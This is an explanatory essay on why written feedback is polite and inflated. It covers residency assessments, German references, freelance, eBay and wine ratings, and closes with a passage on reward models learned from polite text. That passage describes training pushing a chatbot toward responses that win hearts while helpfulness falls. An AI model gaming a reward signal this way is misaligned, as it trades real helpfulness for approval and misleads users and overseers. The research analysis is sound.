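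Supervisors remain polite even on forms that are meant to be informal. Branfield Day, Rassos and colleagues studied a newer kind of assessment at Toronto. A supervisor watches a first-year resident perform one task, such as a conversation with a patient, and writes brief comments as coaching. Supervisors gave written feedback on 94% of these forms. Most comments included coaching phrases such as "next steps are", followed by a specific suggestion.

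But hedging was still pervasive. Branfield Day and colleagues think the supervisors were protecting their relationship with the resident, and infer that the assessments may carry higher stakes than their designers intended. Habit could explain the hedging equally well, since supervisors also hedge about their best residents.

### Why supervisors hold back

At Toronto, supervisors and residents assessed each other, and the residents' assessments could affect a supervisor's promotion, pay and future teaching. Ginsburg and colleagues point out that this gives supervisors a conflict of interest when they assess residents.

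They also suggest that supervisors hedge to protect their own face. A report may reach a programme director or an appeals committee, whose members can compare it with reports from eight other rotations. A supervisor who calls a resident weak when everyone else was impressed will look like a poor judge, and adding "as far as I have been able to observe" reduces that risk.

Supervisors say they add praise more often than they remove criticism. *Assessor discomfort and failure to fail in clinical performance assessments* surveyed 50 people who assess trainees, of whom 23 had given a trainee negative assessment information in the past year. Among those who answered each question, 18 of 22 said they had emphasised positive things to make the trainee feel better, but only four of 21 said they had made the assessment sound nicer than it was, and four of 23 said they had left out some of the negative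 information.

If those answers are accurate, a careful reader can usually find the criticism. But people may not notice that they are softening a message, or may not want to admit it. The questions were also about delivering bad news, so they didn't cover assessors who had withheld all of it.

Some supervisors pass trainees whose work they consider unsatisfactory. For *Failure to Fail*, Dudek, Marks and Regehr interviewed 21 supervisors at the University of Ottawa about why this happens. The supervisors described four obstacles to failing a trainee: they lacked documentation, they didn't know what to document, they expected the trainee to appeal, and the programme had little remedial help to offer. These are practical problems that a supervisor with no concern for the trainee's feelings would face too. Training hospital supervisors to be franker would not remove them, though people may find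 it easier to blame paperwork than to admit to avoiding an awkward conversation.

### Reading between the lines

Doctors who read these reports know they are polite and have learned to allow for it. Ginsburg, Regehr and colleagues (2015), in *Reading between the lines*, gave 24 supervising physicians the comments on 15 or 16 residents each, without the ratings. The physicians, who had an average of nine years' experience, sorted the residents into four categories, from outstanding to unsafe, ranked them within each category, and then explained their decisions in an interview.

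All of the physicians who read the comments said, directly or indirectly, that they had to read between the lines. They looked for what they called red flags, which could be good or bad. "Exemplary" and "chief resident material" indicated an outstanding resident, while "good" and "solid" suggested a problem. They gave little weight to praise for hard work, which one physician described as "those nice things you say about everyone". If the comments praised a resident's effort but never mentioned knowledge, some readers suspected that the resident did not know much.

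The readers gave more weight to detailed comments than to general ones, because detail showed that the supervisor had spent time with the resident. They took a long comment as a sign of effort, but they couldn't tell from length whether a resident was excellent or struggling, because they had seen long comments about both.

Readers who rank the residents separately produce similar rankings. Researchers measure this agreement with a reliability coefficient, which runs from 0, when the rankings reflect only the readers' quirks, to 1, when they reflect only differences between the residents.

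| Readers | What they read | Reliability of one reader | Reliability of four readers' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internists from outside the programme | A full year of comments, first cohort | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Internists from outside the programme | A full year of comments, second cohort | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Second-year residents | Comments on first-year residents from an earlier year | 0.56 | 0.84 |

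The first two rows come from *The hidden value of narrative comments for assessment* (2017). Even when readers saw only the first three reports of the year, a single reader's reliability was 0.66 for one cohort and 0.60 for the other.

The third row, from *Cracking the code* (2017), is more surprising, because the readers were trainees. Twelve second-year residents ranked 48 of their predecessors, and their rankings correlated at 0.90 with those of faculty members. The residents used the same verbal clues as the faculty and ranked their predecessors just as well.

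Before anyone knew how residents read supervisors' comments, Ginsburg and colleagues noted a dilemma in these kind reports. A resident who takes "good" literally may not realise how much they need to improve, while one who understands the convention loses the face that the supervisor was trying to protect. *Cracking the code* suggests that by their second year, many residents understand the convention and so lose face.

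But those residents were reading about strangers. People may be less perceptive about comments on their own work. In Benoît and colleagues' experiment, writers who read comments on their own essays allowed for politeness, but not enough.

### What agreement between readers leaves open

Readers who all treat a certain word as a bad sign will give matching rankings, even if supervisors do not use it that way. The comparison of high-rated and low-rated residents is reassuring, since supervisors used faint praise more often for those they rated low. However, those ratings are only a stand-in for supervisors' private judgment.

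The readers also had several reports on each resident, usually from different supervisors, so any one supervisor's habits mattered less. The reliability figures are therefore weak evidence of how well anyone could interpret a single comment from a single rotation.

Decoding the comments does not necessarily tell a reader more than the ratings do. Sherbino's *Assessment Literature (from the last 12 months) that every CE should read* summarises a 2013 study of 903 reports on 63 residents. Ratings from the residents' first two years correlated at about 0.4 with their third-year ratings, and adding the comments did not improve the prediction. The most likely reason is that the same supervisor supplies both, so the comments mostly repeat the ratings.

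Comments may be more useful for spotting trouble early. *Numbers Encapsulate, Words Elaborate* (Ginsburg, Watling and colleagues, 2021) reviews research in which comments helped programmes identify struggling trainees sooner than scores alone did. In *Warnings in early narrative assessment that might predict performance in residency*, early comments on residents whom supervisors trusted less were more likely to mention poor attention to detail, difficulty communicating with patients, and failure to see the "big picture" of a patient's care. Supervisors also tended to describe these residents' problems as deficiencies, but a typical resident's as opportunities to improve. So supervisors do not always soften their wording most for the weakest trainees.

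### Where the code breaks down

Supervisors and their readers have no agreed definitions for the words used in evaluations, so they can interpret the same word differently. In the interviews for *Reading between the lines*, physicians repeatedly treated "improving", "developing" and "evolving" as signs of weakness, since these words imply that the resident had earlier problems. A conscientious supervisor who records that a resident fixed a problem can therefore make the resident look worse.

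Medical schools have trained supervisors to mention both strengths and weaknesses and to do so supportively, but experienced readers often interpret this balance as a sign of a relatively poor resident. Some physicians said they couldn't tell what a suggested improvement meant without knowing whether that supervisor suggested improvements for everybody. According to *Hedging to save face*, attempts to train supervisors to write better comments have had disappointing results, and advice to be supportive may have produced more hedging.

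Readers also disagreed about mixed evidence. When one supervisor praised a resident and another was critical, some physicians concluded that the resident was weak overall. One physician struggled to explain why such a resident didn't belong in the bottom category, and eventually said it was "because someone thinks they're really good".

The differences are larger between institutions. A study of applications to a radiology programme, which Ginsburg and colleagues cite, found that medical schools never used "excellent" for their top category of students, and that at more than half of the schools an "excellent" student could be in the bottom half of the class. A hospital would need to know each school's convention to compare "excellent" students from different schools.

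In *Education Research*, a study of how directors of neurology training read such summaries, many directors found words like "outstanding" and "very good" hard to interpret because their meaning varied so much between schools and writers. One knew that "good" is among the worst things a writer can say, but couldn't tell whether "good write-ups" was a warning or a plain description. The directors also worried that some writers don't know about this code and harm students by calling them "good" and meaning it as praise.

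A reader can't tell from the word alone whether "good" is sincere or tactful, or whether "may" expresses doubt or tact. In *Taken out of context*, Ginsburg, Kogan and colleagues (2020) asked experienced physicians about such words in isolation. The physicians struggled to give them any definite meaning without knowing who had written them, for whom and why. The same phrase can also mean different things on an assessment form and in a reference letter, because the two documents have different purposes.

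### German employment references

German employers have something close to a polite code that everyone can look up, which makes such a code work much better. They use it in the *Arbeitszeugnis*, the written reference that employees can demand when they leave a job. The law requires clear wording and forbids phrases intended to convey something other than their apparent meaning. The courts also expect a reference to be truthful, but kind enough not to make it needlessly hard for the employee to find work.

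Employers who must be both truthful and kind have settled on a scale in which even a poor grade mentions satisfaction. The wording varies a little, but the usual version is this:

| Phrase, in translation | Grade |
|---|---|
| "always to our fullest satisfaction" | Very good |
| "always to our full satisfaction" | Good |
| "to our full satisfaction" | Satisfactory |
| "to our satisfaction" | Adequate |
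| "on the whole to our satisfaction" | Poor |

A German personnel manager would read "to our satisfaction" as the second-lowest grade in the table, though a foreign employer would probably be pleased by it. All five phrases are positive, but their order is known, so an informed reader can recover the exact grade. Only the word "always" separates the grade "good" from "satisfactory", so a sentiment score would be close to useless here.

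The scale can show what employers think only if they use all of it. In 2014 the Federal Labour Court heard the case of a dental receptionist whose reference said "to our full satisfaction" and who wanted the word "always" added. The lower courts had sided with her, citing studies in which almost 90% of references gave a grade of good or very good, which would make a satisfactory one look bad.

The Federal Labour Court disagreed. It held that "satisfactory" was still the middle of the scale, however rarely employers used it, and that an employee who wanted a better grade had to show that she had earned it. It added that some of the references in those studies might have been untruthful and written as favours. The ruling settles the burden of proof in court, but a personnel manager who sees "good" or better nine times out of ten will still read "satisfactory" as below average.

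### Company appraisals and who receives them

Companies increasingly have software that turns managers' comments into scores. Most have neither an official scale of phrases nor colleagues who have spent years reading one another's reports. Speer (2021), in *Scoring Dimension-Level Job Performance From Narrative Comments*, trained programs to score separate aspects of an employee's work from managers' comments. The programs' scores agreed with those of people who read the same text, and were in line with the ratings managers gave in the same appraisal. The programs worked less well on comments written in response to different instructions.

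That is evidence that software can read appraisals roughly as people do. As with students' comments and scores, the agreement doesn't show that the appraisals are candid. We would expect the difficulty with new instructions if managers' conventions depend on what they are asked to write on the form.

Software that learns one translation for everybody works only if managers are equally kind to everybody. Jampol and Zayas (2021), in *Gendered White Lies*, tested whether people are equally kind to women and men, using two poorly written essays. Participants first graded the essays without knowing the writers' sex. They then learned that one writer was called Sarah and the other Andrew, and gave each writer feedback directly. They gave Sarah a higher grade than they had given her essay in private, while Andrew's feedback stayed close to their private assessment.

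The private grade makes this stronger evidence than a comparison of men's and women's appraisals, which might differ because their work did. But the experiment was small, the writers were invented, and the participants were not managers who would face the consequences of overpraising somebody. In real appraisals, comments on women might also be less favourable than comments on men for other reasons, such as prejudice in the private judgment.

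If managers behave like these participants, knowing how much they inflate their appraisals on average will not be enough to correct them. Suppose a manager privately gives a man and a woman 5 out of 10 each, but writes comments that suggest a 5 for him and a 7 for her. A reader who subtracts the average inflation of one point from both will put him at 4 and her at 6, even though the manager thought them equally good. The woman will also have less reason than the man to think she needs to improve.

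## Why do online ratings rise when buyers are no happier?

Unlike managers, who usually have to keep working with the people they appraise, buyers on a website mostly rate strangers, yet their ratings have become more generous over time. In the freelance market that Filippas and colleagues studied, employers gave five stars for 33% of jobs at the start of 2007 and for 85% in 2016. The average score rose from 3.74 to 4.85, and scores below 3 almost disappeared. Average ratings also rose in all four of the other online marketplaces from which they obtained data, including a rival freelance site and a home-rental site.

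Scores could have risen because work improved or because of a change in who was hiring whom. They rose in much the same way for first-time and repeat pairings, so employers learning which freelancers to rehire does not fully explain the increase. The pattern was also similar for new and experienced users, for jobs worth less than $100 and more than $1,000, and for each of the two most common kinds of task. These checks don't rule out that work improved in general, for instance because a better search tool helped every employer find a more suitable freelancer.

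### Predicting stars from words

To allow for such improvements, Filippas and colleagues compared the stars with the comments that employers wrote alongside them. They took 1,492 comments from the earliest quarter of their data and counted the words and short phrases in each, giving more weight to those that appeared in fewer comments. They then trained a program to predict the number of stars from the wording, and used it to estimate how many stars an employer who wrote a later comment would have given under the early standard.

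In the quarterly averages that they used for this comparison, scores rose from 3.96 to 4.86. The program predicted a final average of only 4.25 from the comments. The share of the rise that they attribute to inflation is therefore

(4.86 − 4.25) / (4.86 − 3.96) = 0.61 / 0.90, or about 68%

The other 0.29 stars reflect comments that had become more favourable. Employers may have been happier, or they may have started writing "great" where they used to write "good". If the wording of comments inflated too, 68% understates inflation's share of the rise.

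The estimate depends a lot on the method. When Filippas and colleagues trained the program on 10,555 comments from later years, the share fell to 57%. Both figures come from a 2020 draft. An earlier version, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2017), attributed at least 35–45% of the rise to lower standards. In the abstract of the final article, published in 2022, Filippas and colleagues wrote only that inflation accounted for "much of" the rise. "About half" is a safer summary than "two-thirds".

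Filippas and colleagues treat their estimate as a minimum, but it could also be too high. Comments are an imperfect guide to satisfaction, so a program trained on them tends to underestimate changes in satisfaction. Suppose every employer became one star happier and kept the same standards, but the program's predictions rose by only 0.6 stars. Scores would rise by a full star, and the method would wrongly attribute 40% of that rise to inflation.

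Comparing scores for identical phrases is less open to this problem. Scores for jobs that employers called "terrible" rose by a full star between 2008 and 2015, and scores also rose for "unresponsive", "would not hire again" and favourable phrases such as "good job". The average score across all jobs rose by only about 0.6 stars after 2007, so greater satisfaction can hardly explain a full extra star from employers who called the work terrible. Over nine months, employers' confidential answers on the same platform became less favourable while their public scores rose slightly.

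As scores bunched at the top, they became a poorer guide to which workers were good. Filippas and colleagues calculated that differences between workers, rather than between jobs done by the same worker, accounted for 68% of the variation within a quarter's scores in 2007 but only 30% in 2016.

This calculation assumes that workers' abilities varied as much as before. It also depends on how many jobs each worker did in a quarter, because an average of two scores fits even random scores quite well. If workers did more jobs per quarter in later years, the share would have fallen for that reason alone.

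### When the rater feels the worker's loss

Filippas and colleagues explain the inflation with a model in which raters feel part of the harm that a bad score does to a worker. In one example, half the workers are high-quality and do a good job 80% of the time, and the other half are low-quality and do so 20% of the time. A good job is worth 1 to the employer and a bad job is worth nothing. Employers can't see a worker's quality, so they pay what they expect the work to be worth based on the worker's most recent score, which is either good or bad.

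An employer who gets a good job always gives a good score. One who gets a bad job can report it honestly or hide it behind a good score. Honesty brings a benefit b, which could be the satisfaction of telling the truth or a reputation as a useful reviewer. But a bad score lowers the worker's next pay by an amount D, and the employer feels a share c of that loss. The employer hides the bad job if

b ≤ c × D

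The share c differs between employers. It covers guilt about harming the worker's prospects and more selfish worries, such as that the worker will complain or that other freelancers will avoid a harsh rater.

The worker's loss depends on what other raters do, because that determines how much a good score proves.

| Employers who report bad jobs honestly | Chance that a worker with a good score is high-quality | Pay after a good score | Pay after a bad score | Worker's loss, D |
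|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 80% | .68 | .32 | .36 |
| Half | 60% | .56 | .32 | .24 |
| None | 50% | .50 | .32 | .18 |

A worker's pay after a bad score is the same in every row, because only an honest employer with a bad job gives one. In the bottom row, no employer gives a bad score, so .32 is what a worker would earn if one appeared.

An example with invented numbers shows how scores can climb while the work stays the same. Suppose b is .09 and employers' values of c are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Everybody starts honest, so D is .36, and an employer is better off hiding a bad job if c is at least .25. That applies to three-quarters of employers, but only the half who have just had a bad job face the decision. Each round, a new random half has a bad job and decides whether to hide it, knowing how many employers are now honest.

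The share of good scores starts at 50%, rises to 69% after one round, 76% after two and 78% after three, and settles at 80%, with 40% of employers still honest. Scores in the real market also rose quickly at first and then more slowly. Almost half of the rise in average scores between 2007 and 2016 came in 2007.

### Whether bad scores become costlier

Filippas and colleagues also argue that inflation feeds on itself, because a low score harms the worker more as high scores spread, which makes raters even less willing to give one. In their main model, the harm shrinks instead. In the example, the worker's loss falls from .36 to .225 as more employers hide bad jobs, because a good score is no longer strong evidence of good work. Scores rise only because employers start out more honest than is in their interest, and the shrinking loss slows the rise.

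An appendix to the 2020 draft adds a third kind of result, a disaster, to try to recover the original claim. Only low-quality workers cause disasters, and employers always report them. As employers stop reporting ordinary bad jobs, a growing share of the remaining bad scores comes from disasters, so a bad score becomes stronger evidence that the worker is low-quality. The appendix gives only the algebra. The table shows the results for the same workers as before if a low-quality worker causes a disaster 10% of the time.

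| Employers who report ordinary bad jobs honestly | Chance of high quality after a good score | Chance of high quality after a bad score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| Half | 62% | 18% | 44 points |
| A quarter | 57% | 15% | 41 points |
| None | 53% | 0% | 53 points |

As fewer employers rate honestly, a bad score gets worse for the worker. But an employer choosing between a good score and a bad one cares about the gap between them, and that gap shrinks until only about a quarter of employers are honest. With these numbers, inflation can start to reinforce itself only when most raters are already hiding bad jobs, so this doesn't explain how inflation begins.

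A simpler explanation is possible with a five-star scale, but not in a model with only two scores. Four stars was above average at the start of 2007 and far below average in 2016. An employer who kept giving four stars for decent work would have helped freelancers in 2007 but harmed them in 2016.

The model doesn't distinguish guilt from fear of the worker's reaction. Evidence for guilt comes from the same platform, where confidential scores also began to rise once the platform published their averages, even though workers still couldn't tell who had given which score.

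### Why wine ratings rise too

If ratings inflate because raters feel bad about harming the people they rate, product ratings should inflate less, since a product can't lose work after a bad review. Filippas and colleagues note that product ratings are more spread out than ratings of people, and that earlier research on Amazon found average ratings falling over time, partly because the keenest customers tend to buy and review first.

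Wine ratings do not fit this theory well. In *Expertise, accuracy, and reputation inflation in the wine market*, Janssen and Ribar (2025) analysed 5.4 million English-language reviews on Vivino, a wine app and marketplace. The average rating rose from 3.67 stars in 2014 to 3.86 in 2020. They trained a program on reviews from all years to predict the stars from the text, and its average prediction barely changed, from 3.76 to 3.77. A separate sentiment score for the comments also stayed flat.

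Wine ratings rose only about a quarter as fast as ratings in the freelance market, even though they had more room to rise before reaching five stars. That fits the idea that ratings of people inflate more. But if ratings inflated only because low ones hurt the people being rated, wine ratings should hardly have inflated at all.

Some of the rise may come from how Janssen and Ribar collected their data. They took up to 100 of the most recent reviews of each wine, so the early reviews of popular wines are mostly missing. The 2014 reviews therefore come largely from wines that few people have reviewed since, and Janssen and Ribar cite research showing that more popular wines tend to score higher on Vivino. The average could have risen partly because later reviews covered better-liked wines. The flat predictions are evidence against this, though not very strong, since a program that reads comments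 poorly will understate a real improvement.

The program's predictions for individual reviews were typically off by 0.5 to 0.6 stars. Many comments, such as "Great with slow cooked lamb shanks," reveal little about quality. Predictions were better for the roughly one-fifth of users with the most followers, whom Janssen and Ribar call experts. Experts wrote more often about acid and tannin, while others preferred vaguer words such as "smooth". A mismatch between one reviewer's words and stars is therefore weak evidence of kindness. A change over time in the average mismatch is better evidence, because vague wording affects every year's reviews.

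Janssen and Ribar expected experts to resist rating inflation, since their followers might notice if their standards slipped, but the experts' ratings rose too. The article gives conflicting figures for which group's ratings rose more, though both rose by between 0.15 and 0.25 stars.

Janssen and Ribar suggest that reviewers may rate wines generously because they feel less guilty writing that a wine lacks acid than giving it one star. Reviewers may also copy one another. A rating matched the previous one for the same wine 41% of the time when an expert had given the previous rating, compared with 36% when a non-expert had. These figures don't prove copying, because two people who agree about a wine will also give it the same rating. Copying could spread a change in standards, but it doesn't explain why standards became more generous instead of harsher.

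### Kindness, fear and fakes

Politeness is only one reason for high ratings. Unhappy buyers may leave no rating, sellers may post fake praise, and buyers may fear retaliation from sellers. Any of these can make ratings high, but can make them rise only by becoming stronger over time. Comparing stars with review text detects only some of these changes.

| What changes over time | Stars | Comments | How the text comparison counts it |
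|---|---|---|---|
| Raters become kinder with stars only | Rise | Stay the same | As inflation |
| Raters become kinder with stars and words | Rise | Become more positive | As greater satisfaction |
| More unhappy buyers stay silent | Rise | Become more positive | As greater satisfaction |
| Sellers post more fake praise | Rise | Become more positive | As greater satisfaction |

Missing reviews, fake reviews and retaliation are unlikely to explain much of the rise in the freelance market. Employers left feedback on 82% of finished jobs, and the share of those employers who added a written comment showed no trend. Only an employer who had paid for a job could review it, which made fake reviews expensive. The platform released both sides' reviews at the same time, so a freelancer couldn't see a bad score and give one in return.

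Fake reviews are a bigger problem where anyone can post. Filippas and colleagues cite research by Luca and Zervas, who found that reviews marked as suspicious by Yelp's filter became more common over time. Restaurants used fake reviews to praise themselves and to harm competitors, so the fakes don't always push ratings up.

Having to defend a complaint can also change who complains. Proserpio and Zervas found that hotels received fewer but longer negative reviews after they began replying to reviews. The researchers think guests became less willing to post short complaints that they couldn't defend. The remaining reviews would make such a hotel look better even if its guests were no happier.

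Retaliation was a risk on eBay when buyers and sellers could see each other's feedback before posting their own. Dellarocas and Wood studied 51,062 rare-coin auctions from 2002. When the buyer posted first, the seller replied with a negative comment 24% of the time if the buyer's comment was negative, and less than 0.1% of the time if it was positive.

Some of those sellers may have had genuine complaints, since a sale that goes wrong can annoy both sides. Dellarocas and Wood claimed "rigorous evidence" in an early draft that traders repaid good and bad feedback in kind, but in the published abstract they wrote only that their results were consistent with this.

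eBay later stopped sellers from rating buyers negatively. Hui and colleagues note that buyers were still reluctant to share bad experiences afterwards, so fear of retaliation can't have been their only reason.

### What silence on eBay reveals

In the coin auctions that Dellarocas and Wood studied, buyers left feedback on only 68% of purchases, and 99% of that feedback was positive. To estimate what the silent buyers thought, Dellarocas and Wood looked at comments from both buyers and sellers. They treated silence as a kind of feedback and counted how often each combination occurred, taking into account the order of posting. One of the 25 combinations was a positive comment from the seller followed by silence from the buyer. They then looked for the mix of private experiences and posting habits that best reproduced these frequencies.

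This works because the share of buyers who stay silent varies with the seller's feedback. Buyers were silent in 26% of auctions where the seller posted praise, 52% where the seller was also silent, and 71% where the seller posted a neutral or negative comment. If silence were unrelated to how the sale went, these figures should be much closer together.

In their most detailed model, 78.9% of buyers were satisfied, 20.4% mildly dissatisfied and 0.7% very dissatisfied. The Robert H. Smith School of Business (2008) at the University of Maryland gives the same figures for the published version. Combined with the number of comments, they suggest what lay behind the silence, provided that buyers posted only what they meant. For every 100 purchases, the result is roughly this:

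| Buyer's experience | Posted praise | Posted a neutral or negative comment | Stayed silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 67 | 0 | 12 |
| Dissatisfied | 0 | 1 | 20 |

On these figures, more than 60% of silent buyers were dissatisfied, and only about one dissatisfied buyer in 30 complained publicly. Most of the gap between public feedback and private judgment came from people who wrote nothing, so analyzing comments could not have revealed that part of it.

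The table assumes that no dissatisfied buyer posted praise. A polite buyer might well have done so, in which case more than 21% were dissatisfied. The comments on eBay would not help to identify these buyers, because praise there was customarily extravagant. A typical positive comment was something like "Great transaction - A+++", which could come from a delighted buyer or a merely tolerant one.

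The estimate could also be too high, because nobody asked these buyers whether they were satisfied. The basic version of the model assumes that a trader's chance of posting feedback depends only on how the sale went for them. If people who never leave feedback trade with each other, their silence raises the estimate of dissatisfaction even if they were satisfied. Some silent buyers also had nothing to review, since 81% of sellers' negative comments were about buyers who had never paid.

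Hui and colleagues suggest a more innocent reason for some of the silence: buyers post when they have learned something others don't know. A good experience tells other buyers more when the seller is unknown than when the seller already has hundreds of positive ratings. The researchers followed new eBay sellers through their first year and found, as this explanation predicts, that buyers were more likely to rate a seller's earlier sales than later ones. The comparison included only sellers with at least 86 sales, so bad sellers dropping out doesn't explain the result.

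Hui and colleagues also studied negative ratings that buyers had left by mistake and that eBay later removed. After such a rating appeared, other buyers became more likely to rate the seller, and their ratings were more likely to be negative. Hui and colleagues interpret this to mean that the mistaken rating made buyers less sure of the seller, so their own experience became more informative. A visible complaint may also make the next unhappy buyer feel less rude about complaining, and the two explanations are hard to separate.

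Their estimate of the gap is smaller than Dellarocas and Wood's. They asked regular online shoppers in the United States how often a purchase from a high-quality seller goes well, and the answer was 10 percentage points lower than average ratings would suggest. Dellarocas and Wood found a gap of about 20 points, but they included both good and bad sellers and studied a single kind of auction 20 years earlier.

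Dellarocas and Wood recommend that eBay publish how many of each seller's sales received no feedback. If Hui and colleagues are right, buyers should compare that number only between sellers with similar records, because missing feedback is normal for a well-known seller but probably a worse sign for a new one.

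## What goes wrong when a reward is learned from polite text?

An experienced eBay buyer knows that nearly every seller gets praise, and can discount that praise. A system that learns a reward function from the same praise discounts it only if its designers account for politeness. Otherwise, the system overvalues whatever people praise out of politeness and chooses more of it.

### From comments to rewards

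The simplest way to learn values from tone is a method that predates today's chatbots. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, imagine a household robot that has to work out from its owner's remarks where it should recharge. One program gives each remark a sentiment score, rescaled to run from −30 to 30. Another works out what the remark is about. "Good job" is about whatever the robot has just done, "You should have gone to the living room" is about an alternative, and "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen" is about the kitchen. A regression then finds the values that best explain the scores:

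tone = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + random error

Each f records how much the remark refers to one feature, such as being in the kitchen, and each w is the value the owner puts on that feature. The learner takes the tone and the features as inputs and solves for w. If the tone of remarks about the kitchen averages −10, the learner sets the kitchen's w to −10 and stays out.

To test the method, Sumers and colleagues first had 104 pairs of people play a game. In each of ten rounds, one player had eight seconds to steer a robot and collect coloured objects worth between −10 and 10 points, without knowing their values. The other player, the teacher, could see the values and sent chat messages after each round. An object's colour determined whether it gained or lost points, and its shape determined how many, so teachers could write things like "The light-blue squares are high valued". Another 148 people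 then each taught one of three programs instead of a person.

| Learner | Average score, as a share of the best possible |
|---|---|
| Literal: applies the regression as it stands | 34.7% |
| Neural network trained on the human games | 35.0% |
| Pragmatic: adds two assumptions to the regression | 42.8% |
| Human | 44.3% |

People did only slightly better than the pragmatic learner, although they also saw their score after each round, which the programs did not.

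The pragmatic learner treats a neutral message as praise, with a tone of +15, and assumes that features the teacher doesn't mention are probably bad. The first assumption made sense in this game, because teachers often wrote just "pink circles" to mean that the learner should collect them. But when referees or managers leave out a criticism, they often write something neutral instead, which the learner would wrongly treat as praise. The teachers also had a reason to be blunt, since their bonus depended on the learner's score, so the results don't show how well the method handles tactful feedback.

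Word choice, like tone, is a clue to what people value. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, built a program that infers customers' preferences from how they describe the flight they want. Someone who asks for "the JetBlue flight", when it is also the most expensive one, probably cares about the airline and may still like cheap flights. The program makes these inferences by assuming that customers choose words partly to get the right flight now and partly to reveal preferences that will help with later bookings.

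In a booking game, this program picked the best of three new flights 59.1% of the time, compared with a third for guessing. A version that used only which flight the customer wanted scored 52.8%, and one that used only the wording scored 57.8%. Lin and colleagues tested the program on the 91 games in which the players had communicated best, so ordinary customers might be harder to understand. The program doesn't model politeness, because nobody's feelings are at stake when a customer asks for a flight, but it could be extended to do so by assuming that speakers also want to be kind, as Yoon and colleagues' model does.

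### How politeness biases the estimates

Suppose that the tone of each comment includes some politeness on top of the writer's private judgment. For a whole set of comments,

t = Fw + p + e

where t lists the tones, each row of F lists the features that one comment refers to, w holds the true values, p is the politeness in each comment, and e is random error. A learner that ignores p and uses ordinary least squares gets

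ŵ = (FᵀF)⁻¹Fᵀt = w + (FᵀF)⁻¹Fᵀp + (FᵀF)⁻¹Fᵀe

The last term averages out as comments accumulate, but the middle one does not. It is the result of regressing politeness on the features, so any politeness that a feature predicts is counted as part of that feature's value. Sumers and colleagues' learner differs slightly from least squares because it starts by assuming that every value is probably near zero. But a single comment about one feature moves its estimate 98% of the way to that comment's tone, so this assumption removes almost none of the error.

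When each comment is about a single outcome, an outcome's estimated value is its true value plus the average politeness of the comments about it. Politeness is therefore harmless if it averages zero for every outcome, with kind and harsh comments cancelling out. It is also harmless if its average is the same for every outcome and the learner only has to rank them.

Equal politeness does matter when the learner has to decide whether something is worth having at all. Sumers and colleagues scale the features in each comment to add up to 1. If teachers added 5 to the tone of every message, the learner would therefore add 5 to the value of every feature and collect objects worth −2. Adding a constant to the regression would not help, because the messages would look the same whether the teachers were 5 points kinder or every object was worth 5 points more.

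Compression also preserves the ranking of outcomes. If people express only half of every value, good or bad, every estimate is half what it should be. A system that weighs these estimates against something on an undistorted scale, such as money, will give them too little weight.

The learner treats a bad outcome as good when politeness raises people's evaluations of it by more than its harm lowers them. If an outcome is worth −3 and people add 5 out of politeness, the learner values it at +2.

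Politeness can also change how outcomes rank if different people comment on them. Suppose two freelancers' reports are both worth 3, but kind clients write as if a report were worth 4 more than it is, while blunt clients add nothing. If kind clients write 80% of the comments on the first freelancer and 20% of those on the second, the learner values their reports at 6.2 and 3.8. A regression with a term for each client can correct this if enough clients have hired both freelancers. If the two freelancers' clients have never judged the same work, nothing in the comments shows whether the first freelancer is better or just has kinder clients.

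### A worked example

Suppose a system commissions market reports and learns from one client's comments. Report A is muddled, B is good and C contains invented figures. On a scale where having no report is worth 0, their true values are −6, 8 and −10. The client halves the value, adds 5 to be kind, and never lets the tone fall below 2:

tone = the larger of 2 and 5 + value/2

| | A: muddled | B: good | C: invented figures |
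|---|---|---|---|
| True value | −6 | 8 | −10 |
| Tone | 2 | 9 | 2 |
| Tone minus 5 | −3 | 4 | −3 |
| Tone minus 5, then doubled | −6 | 8 | −6 |

A learner that treats tone as value ranks report A above having no report, and level with the invented figures in C. Someone who knows that the client adds 5 can subtract it, which makes A and C negative again. Doubling the result undoes the compression and recovers the values of A and B exactly. But C also comes out at −6, because the client gives a tone of 2 to any value of −6 or below, so no formula based on tone alone can separate A from C.

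The remaining error can lead to a bad decision. If a cheap freelancer delivers a report like B half the time and one like C the other half, hiring that freelancer is worth −1 on average. The corrected estimates average +1, so the system would hire the freelancer.

More comments from the same client would make the learner more certain without fixing the error, since a thousand comments on C would still average 2. With Sumers and colleagues' settings, the learner's uncertainty about a feature (measured as a standard deviation) falls from 5 points to about 0.07 after 100 comments, but its uncorrected estimate for C would still be 12 points too high.

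Since the comments on A and C are identical, the learner needs another kind of evidence, such as whether the client ever used the report.

### Why comparisons only partly help

Many reward models, which are programs that predict how good a response is, learn from choices between two responses instead of from scores. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

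where r_A and r_B are the rewards. Only the difference between them matters, so if an evaluator adds 5 to both, the two fives cancel. They don't cancel if the evaluator adds more to one than to the other.

Comparing reports can't undo pooling either, if the comparison relies on the same comments. A program that compared the client's comments on A and C would find a tone of 2 for each and rate them equal. Asking the client which report is worse could reveal the difference, because the answer would add a judgment missing from the comments.

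Comparisons also lack a zero point. The fact that B beats A and A beats C doesn't establish whether A is worth having, unless "no report" is one of the options.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, tried to keep this absolute information. They used a language model to sort people's follow-up messages to chatbots by how satisfied the person seemed with the previous response. They then trained a reward model on four levels, from outright rejection to explicit satisfaction. This model was better than models trained on comparisons at telling well-received responses from badly received ones across different conversations. The test favoured it, though, because the test and training labels came from much the same procedure.

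### How optimisation makes the errors worse

A mistaken estimate of reward does more damage when a system is trained to maximise it. During training, the system tries many responses and learns to produce the ones with the highest estimated reward. Among equally good responses, those are the ones that people are most polite about. If two failures get the same polite reaction, training does not steer the system away from the worse one, and steers it towards that one if it is easier to produce.

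A similar thing happened at Meta, with heart reactions instead of written comments. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which of a chatbot's responses would get a heart from the user. They then trained three versions of the chatbot, each with a different weight on this prediction.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
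|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

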